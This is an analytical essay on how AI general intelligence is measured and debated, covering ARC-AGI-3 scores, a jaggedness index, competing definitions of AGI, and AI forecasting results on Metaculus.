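Until the summer of 2026, simple puzzle games were a good example of something people could do and the best models could not. The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did on the test. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Much of the trouble came from how the test was connected to the model. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed its record of the game when this grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of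 a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's later tests of the model in both set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores and costs at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
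|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The test cost less when the model reasoned more, because it then needed fewer moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again only with the special set-up.

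The standard set-up tests how well a model decides what to write down, which matters for long tasks. But people playing these games remember what they were just thinking, so the set-up that preserves a model's reasoning is a fairer comparison with people. The best models now match people in that comparison.

### Clocks and physical tasks

Children learn to read analogue clocks at school, but Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 reports that one leading model read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This result predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Given how quickly the puzzle scores changed, these newer models may not have the same trouble.

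Physical tasks are harder to compare. A language model can't fold a shirt unless someone connects it to a robot, and then the result depends on the robot's hands and cameras as well as on the model. None of the scores above measures physical ability.

### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

People usually call this mix of strengths and weaknesses the "jagged frontier." *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, describes the limit of what AI can do as an irregular line, with some tasks inside it and others that seem about as difficult outside.

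The consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. Some worked on 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of these tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

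Other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the notes, although the spreadsheet looked complete. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those who used it, a difference of about 19 percentage points.

The researchers had designed the investment problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The drop shows that AI can make skilled people worse at a task, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the problem. But people still can't judge whether a model will handle a task well by how hard the task seems to them.

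### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, also led the work on the grid of AGI levels. For each task, the method compares the model's score with those of people:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

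The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores vary. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. To keep extreme results from dominating, anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above people at everything, or equally far below them, has a J of 0.

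Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. The human average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles from the ARC series, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2%.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
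|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tests and less uneven, because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. Two tests are far too few to generalize about these models, but they show how much the index depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics score compares Gemini with people who are good at mathematics. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z in mathematics might well reach the limit of 3, which would raise its J from 1.50 to about 2.0.

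The limit also hides some unevenness. A model with a true z of 4 on one task and 40 on another would get 3 for both and a J of 0. This could become a practical problem as models outperform people by wide margins on more tasks.

Morris and colleagues point out that people's abilities are uneven too. A concert pianist, for example, may be bad at chess. They therefore compare models with groups of people and call a model jagged only if its pattern of strengths differs from the typical human one, so whether a model counts as jagged depends on the comparison as much as on the model.

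### Training on answers that software can check

One proposed cause of the unevenness is how companies train models after the models have learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Automatic marking is easy for mathematics and much of programming, so a model can practise them much as AlphaZero practised its games.

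No program can reliably grade a marketing plan or an animated film. Companies can instead use preference training, in which human raters pick the best of several answers, but raters are slow and don't always agree. If this explanation is right, models should be best at tasks that are easiest to check. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, expects this pattern in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls the model impressive but suspects that it will run into many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks.

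The models' record in mathematics and their much lower score on freelance projects both fit this explanation. Their trouble reading clocks fits less well. A program could draw millions of clock faces and mark a model's answers perfectly, so clock reading should have been easy to train. Perhaps developers had little reason to bother. The rise in freelance scores, about sixteenfold in a year, also fits less well, because only people can judge the work. Either companies have found ways to train on such work, or some of the skill that models gain from checkable tasks carries over to it.

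Morris and colleagues only suggest that this kind of training "may increase jaggedness", and they did not test it. A good test would be to give the extra training to one of two copies of the same model, then compare their profiles. They propose that developers measure jaggedness at different stages of training, which would go part of the way towards such a test.

### Uneven data

Training data also contains far more examples of some tasks than of others. The internet is full of computer code and discussions of how to fix it. Pictures of clocks are common too, but advertisers usually set the hands to about ten past ten, and few captions mention the time. This may be why models did poorly at reading clocks, though it is only a guess.

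Better evidence that familiar material raises scores comes from a programming benchmark described in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. GPT-4 performed very well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A sharp drop at that date is difficult to explain unless the model had seen the earlier problems or their solutions, though the later problems might have been harder.

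A model that remembers answers from its training data may look better on a test than it is in practice. Memory can't explain solutions to open problems, whose answers weren't in the data, but training on a wide range of texts may still have helped by supplying methods from distant parts of mathematics that few people know together.

### Moravec's observation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or board games far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Perception took far more computation than reasoning. Deep Blue, for example, later beat Kasparov at chess but needed a person to move its pieces.

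Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

The clock scores fit this pattern, as does Gemini 2.5 Pro's combination of strong mathematics and weak visual reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. The model got around the problem by replacing looking and exploring with reasoning about symbols, which suits it much better. A robot would have more trouble doing this in a cluttered kitchen, because a few exact rules can't describe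 a kitchen.

Moravec's observation about what is easy for computers can be checked against each new model, and it no longer holds for every visual task. His evolutionary explanation is hard to test directly because no experiment can rerun evolution.

### Weak transfer between skills

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about IQ scores may also apply to closely related skills. A person who can do advanced algebra can almost certainly solve a word problem about fruit. *Jagged Intelligence* argues that we can't make the same inference about AI, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

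The essay's main example is a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. A solver who has learned that such numbers usually need subtracting will answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

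The Apple study shows that, in models now at least a year old, a skill could break down when the wording of a problem changed. It does not measure transfer, which is whether getting better at one skill improves another. Irrelevant details can distract people too, so researchers would also have to give people the altered problems to show that models handle such changes worse.

GPT-6 Astra, however, played the games in ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people. The games are new to the player and come without instructions, so a model has to apply what it learned elsewhere. Marcus replies that nobody knows yet how robust this ability is. The games are small and have fixed rules, and a model that masters them may still struggle to apply what it knows to a freelance client's vague instructions.

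## Does an uneven set of superhuman abilities amount to general intelligence?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or named a test for it. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI, though the model had just mastered its puzzle games.

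They were all talking about the same model. Whether its uneven abilities amount to general intelligence depends partly on facts, such as whether skill at one task carries over to others, and partly on how much each ability should count.

### How weights change the answer

Suppose a test measures three abilities, each out of 100. System A scores 100, 20 and 60, and system B scores 60 on all three. To get one overall score, someone has to give each ability a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

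| Weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| one third each | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 48 | 60 |

In the second row, for example, A's score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 68. The systems are the same in every row. A scores higher than B whenever the first ability has more weight than the second, and we cannot determine whether the first ability should have more weight by testing A or B further.

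A weighted average also lets a very high score make up for a very low one. Other ways of combining scores limit this effect. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives A 49 and B 60. If only the worst ability counts, A gets 20.

*The Relativity of AGI* states the problem in general form. It measures a system's generality by its average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each task. These probabilities act as the weights. The paper concludes that the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if no distribution is specified. It also proves that a system can stop qualifying as AGI after a very small change in the distribution, if the change raises the probability of tasks that the system fails.

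### Three measures of general intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the system, or agent. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The sign Σ means adding up the results, and the total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

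An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which shrinks quickly as the environment gets more complicated. If the shortest program that describes the environment has 10 bits, the weight is 1/1,024, and with 20 bits it is about one in a million. Suppose the three abilities in the example were environments with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so A would score 0.625 and B 0.525.

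This measure rewards success in as many environments as possible, but gives far more weight to simple ones. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the weights still depend on which language someone chooses.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Leaving out several details, his measure is

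efficiency ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those the system has practised. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is how much it has practised. If one system masters an unfamiliar game after ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. AlphaZero would score low for its chess because it needed so many practice games.

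GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is harder to rate. The model needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly all levels, so it learned each game efficiently once it started playing. But it had already trained on an enormous amount of text. People also start with knowledge, from their upbringing and from evolution, and there is no agreed way to measure their prior knowledge and the model's in the same unit.

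*A Definition of AGI* uses a list of abilities instead. Its ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate across people. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
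| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's page still listed only these two models. Both scored zero at storing long-term memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and sticking to a user's corrections over time.

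A system scores well on this measure by having no gaps, and superhuman ability adds nothing to its score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score.

Weighting the domains equally is a choice, and GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52% if memory storage counted double. But the weights can't change which systems qualify as AGI, because qualifying requires a score of 100%, which means full marks in every domain. Whether a system qualifies depends on which domains are included and how high the standard is in each.

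### Intelligence without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single right way to weight the different abilities. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Schneider objects to the common picture of AI progressing from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence, because today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to match an ordinary adult. AI may therefore never pass through a human-like stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could be caught off guard.

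Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the view that different sets of abilities can reach the same level on a single scale, as hikers on different paths can all pass a mountain's three-quarter mark. They reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no natural way to list or weigh them. They also question why people should be the standard, since apes seem to have general intelligence too, and nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea.

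One strange mistake is weak evidence about a system's intelligence. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real patterns in images that people can't see. The mistake therefore shows that the classifier works differently from human vision, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has learned or understood nothing, as critics have claimed.

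Their argument covers only isolated mistakes and small groups of tasks. A model might misread one clock by chance, but if it misreads half of them, it can't be relied on to tell the time.

Language models' abilities seem to be closely related, whereas the many-dimensional view suggests that different abilities might have little to do with one another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. The best single weighted combination of the five scores accounted for 90% of the variation between models, compared with 40–60% for typical sets of cognitive tests given to people. Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer allowed for release dates.

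Language models fall roughly along one line on these tests, and the choice of weights hardly affects their ranking. Weights matter for A and B because one has a strength where the other has none. But language models learn from similar texts, and all five benchmarks are written tests. The models may share the same gaps, and a line that ranks them against each other does not necessarily apply to people or chess engines.

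Krakauer's evidence that models are becoming more specialised is weaker. The share fell to 64% in the newest group, but that group has only four models. After he removed the common factor, the remaining differences between scores had an average correlation of −0.24. Subtracting a shared average from five scores produces about −0.25 by itself, so this is little evidence of specialisation.

### Are people general?

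Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people are specialists too. They think evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people believe their intelligence is general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is bad at chess compared with ordinary chess software.

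They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialised systems to reach it first, and doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would be the best at either.

Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Musk and Hassabis say the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so in practice people can handle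 only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The objection sets too low a standard for general intelligence, since a cheap programmable calculator with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. The reply's standard is too high for any finite system to meet, because every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. It therefore can't explain why a person seems so much more general than a chess engine.

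The case for specialisation also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. That average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have much more in common, so one method may do well on many of them.

AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model are specialised systems. But a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, did better at the mathematical olympiad than the company's specialised systems had a year earlier, though it had extra training in mathematics.

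Superhuman adaptability still depends on how tasks are weighted, because Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to useful tasks but leave open how to judge usefulness. Their definition also requires the ability to learn any human task better than people do, which is broader than many definitions of AGI.

### The case that current models are already general

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023. They compared the language models of the time with the 1945 computer ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine.

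The fullest recent version is a February 2026 article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. As Johnson explains for the University of California, they begin by arguing that a machine can have general intelligence without being perfect or good at everything, since no person is either. It also need not think like a person or surpass people.

They then describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than this.

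The case has become stronger. Nine months later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model has at least contributed to work at the third level. But these levels mostly measure how well models perform, and their record on breadth is weaker.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, collects reactions to the article. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, under which an AGI must manage "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can. The best agent matched freelancers on only 41% of projects, far short of almost all. But no single freelancer could have done such a wide range of work. The agent may well have more breadth than any one person but less than people have collectively, and the definition doesn't specify which of these an AGI must match.

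In the comments, the philosopher Daniel Story accuses the article of changing its standard. It defines AGI by what people can do, but when critics object that language models have no bodies, it calls the objection a bias towards humans. Chen and colleagues point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. That is a good reason to leave out movement, but doing so gives physical skills a weight of zero, which the definition alone does not require.

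Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, argues that behaviour alone can't be enough for intelligence. His example is a table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation, which would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Nobody could build it, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect his point that the way a system produces its answers matters.

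He is right that the process is relevant evidence. Still, when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, something in the model must have worked out the answer, because there was no answer to look up. This is true whether or not the process resembles human thought.

### The case that they do not generalise

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which benchmarks don't test well. In the 1960s, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but this did not show that pigeons could reason flexibly.

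They also describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. Agreement on easy cases would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles hard ones.

Some of their other evidence is out of date. They play down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, applied to problems that may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention can't explain the result on the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 160 years.

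Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, writing with David and John Krakauer in 2025, says more precisely what generalisation involves. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) summarises their view as intelligence doing "more with less". For example, the inverse-square law applies to gravity, electric forces and sound, so someone who has understood it in one case can adapt it to the others. A large collection of separate calculators does "more with more", because each new kind of problem needs a new calculator.

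It is unclear which description fits today's models. GPT-6 Astra reduced each ARC-AGI-3 game to a compact set of rules, which looks like doing more with less. The Riemann proof doesn't look like that, since nobody has yet condensed it into something people can read.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell believes researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She wants to adapt methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer either. One method is to change everything about a problem except the idea needed to solve it, and see whether the system still succeeds.

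### An archipelago of experts

Kilov objects that people often fail Mitchell's test. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 participants found this solution without a hint that the story was relevant.

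Expert skills also transfer poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large store of separate patterns. If that counts as intelligence in people, then an "archipelago" of millions of specialised systems, with no unifying principles, should count as general intelligence too.

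But these studies measure whether an existing skill transfers, not how easily people learn a new one. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 76–100% of participants found at least part of the solution when a single sentence told them to use the story. KataGo can't use such a hint about its blind spot and has to be retrained. So people can make use of a hint in a way that a collection of fixed experts can't.

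A collection of specialized systems may be as useful in practice as a general intelligence if new tasks rarely fall outside every system's field. It would still need to understand a vague request, divide it into parts and choose a system for each, which is already a fairly broad ability.

Kilov suggests that current language models already resemble an archipelago. One difference is that they can often use a hint that a user gives them in plain words.

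### The claim that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They reason that computers can only run mathematical models and that no adequate model exists for complex systems such as people and their surroundings, so no computer could reproduce human intelligence.

Their argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about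 130 times the original stake, while the median player has about half a per cent of their stake left.

They think human life is also non-ergodic and far less regular than this gamble. Machine learning relies on new situations resembling those in the training data. If they don't, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith answer two common objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply that this proves only that a suitable network exists, and training may never find it. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. They reply that this would require measuring the state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can do.

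Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that general intelligence is impossible for machines. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. Weather is also a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, and DeepMind's model predicts hurricane tracks better than professional forecasters do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work for limited purposes. They would need to show that no partial model could be good enough for general intelligence, and people seem to manage with partial models of the world. A machine also doesn't have to reproduce human thinking to do well, as AlphaZero shows in chess.

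They concede that flaws in benchmarks do not prove them right. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported serious flaws in 59% of 138 problems that a strong model kept failing on a popular programming test. These flaws make the test a poor measure of ability, but they do not show that the model lacks the ability.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data. AI's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games and its recent solutions to open mathematical problems count against this prediction. One could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules and are not complex in the relevant sense. The prediction would then apply only to open-ended work, where AI's scores are still low but rising quickly.

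### Facts and weights

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human ability tests or learning efficiency, and it could not be clearly judged under economic definitions without data on how many workers AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might score some definitions differently.

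More evidence could settle some of these disagreements but not others.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does learning one skill improve others? | Fact | Training one of two identical models on the skill, then testing both on other tasks |
| Do abilities rise and fall together? | Fact | Scores from more kinds of systems, on more than written tests |
| Can machines cope with open-ended situations? | Fact | Trials on new work under changing conditions |
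| Should memory or physical skill count, and how much? | Weights | A stated purpose |
| Can brilliance at one task make up for failure at another? | Weights | A stated purpose |
| Does it matter how a system reaches its answers? | Definition | A decision about what "intelligence" means |

The weights are less arbitrary when someone has a particular use in mind. A mathematician who needs system A's best ability and can do the rest herself has good reason to prefer A. Someone choosing a system to run a household without supervision would probably prefer B, because a score of 20 on a task such as noticing a fire could be disastrous.

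## Where do human limits leave room for machines to do better?

Machines can beat people by a wide margin only at tasks where people fall well short of the best possible result. Chess is one such task. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the best human players could once beat the best programs with a one-pawn head start, and now need about 2.4 pawns. More intelligence wouldn't help with guessing coin tosses, because everyone is right about half the time.

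### The argument that few tasks are like chess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Part of their case is that the main human limitation is speed, which matters a great deal in chess but not in most other work. When a real-world task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people run the rest.

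*AI as Normal Technology* argues that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves and can't be reduced, and that people are already close to that limit. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan adds that some tasks have other kinds of limits. Medical research, for example, depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

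Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. They consider the self-interest condition essential because participants in many persuasion tests have little or nothing to lose. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. These results provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

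Forecasting is easier to test, because contests can score forecasts against what actually happens.

### Irreducible error and the Brier score

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70%, which scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is

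0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Someone who says 60% can expect

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The irreducible error, p(1 − p), is 0.21 here. The forecaster's own error, (f − p)², is only 0.01 for someone who is ten percentage points off.

Luck makes such a small difference hard to see. On a single question, the worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. After 100 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 12% of the time. The better forecaster would need about 340 questions for their expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

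The amount of irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose that half of these 70% events have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and that someone learns to tell them apart. That person's expected score falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The perfect forecaster's 0.21 was the best possible expected score only without that information.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, separate error from a lack of knowledge, which better data and models could reduce, from randomness that nobody could ever model. They argue that researchers can't establish how predictable something is, especially in an open system that keeps changing. World politics is such a system, so the claim that people are near the limit of predicting it is a guess. The obvious test is whether anyone can predict it better.

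### The Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, that both people and AI systems can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the standings of the summer contest on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026), the first time an AI had won the Cup.

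De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, partly because models have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring 2026 Cup.

The simple bots that Metaculus builds itself have done much worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of them came 37th in the summer 2025 Cup and 23rd that fall, and that another came 33rd in spring 2026. Preseen's system finished 30 places higher in that last contest, which suggests that much of a bot's success depends on how its makers have it gather news and combine forecasts.

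The Cup is a poor test of the prediction about trained people, though. Anyone can enter, and of more than 1,100 people in the spring contest, only about 54 answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Points add up over the contest, which favours entrants who keep answering, as bots do. Finishing first among hundreds also takes some luck.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

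On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each season. The last column illustrates each average with a single example in which the professionals gave a probability of 70% to what happened.

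| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability, if the professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). But Metaculus warned after the spring contest that such a result doesn't establish a tie, because the true difference may not be zero. The summer p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. In the 70% example, the bots' true level could be anywhere from about 66% to 74%.

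In spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were somewhat better on questions that asked for a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, and worse on the others, though Metaculus cautions that these samples are small. In summer, people took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

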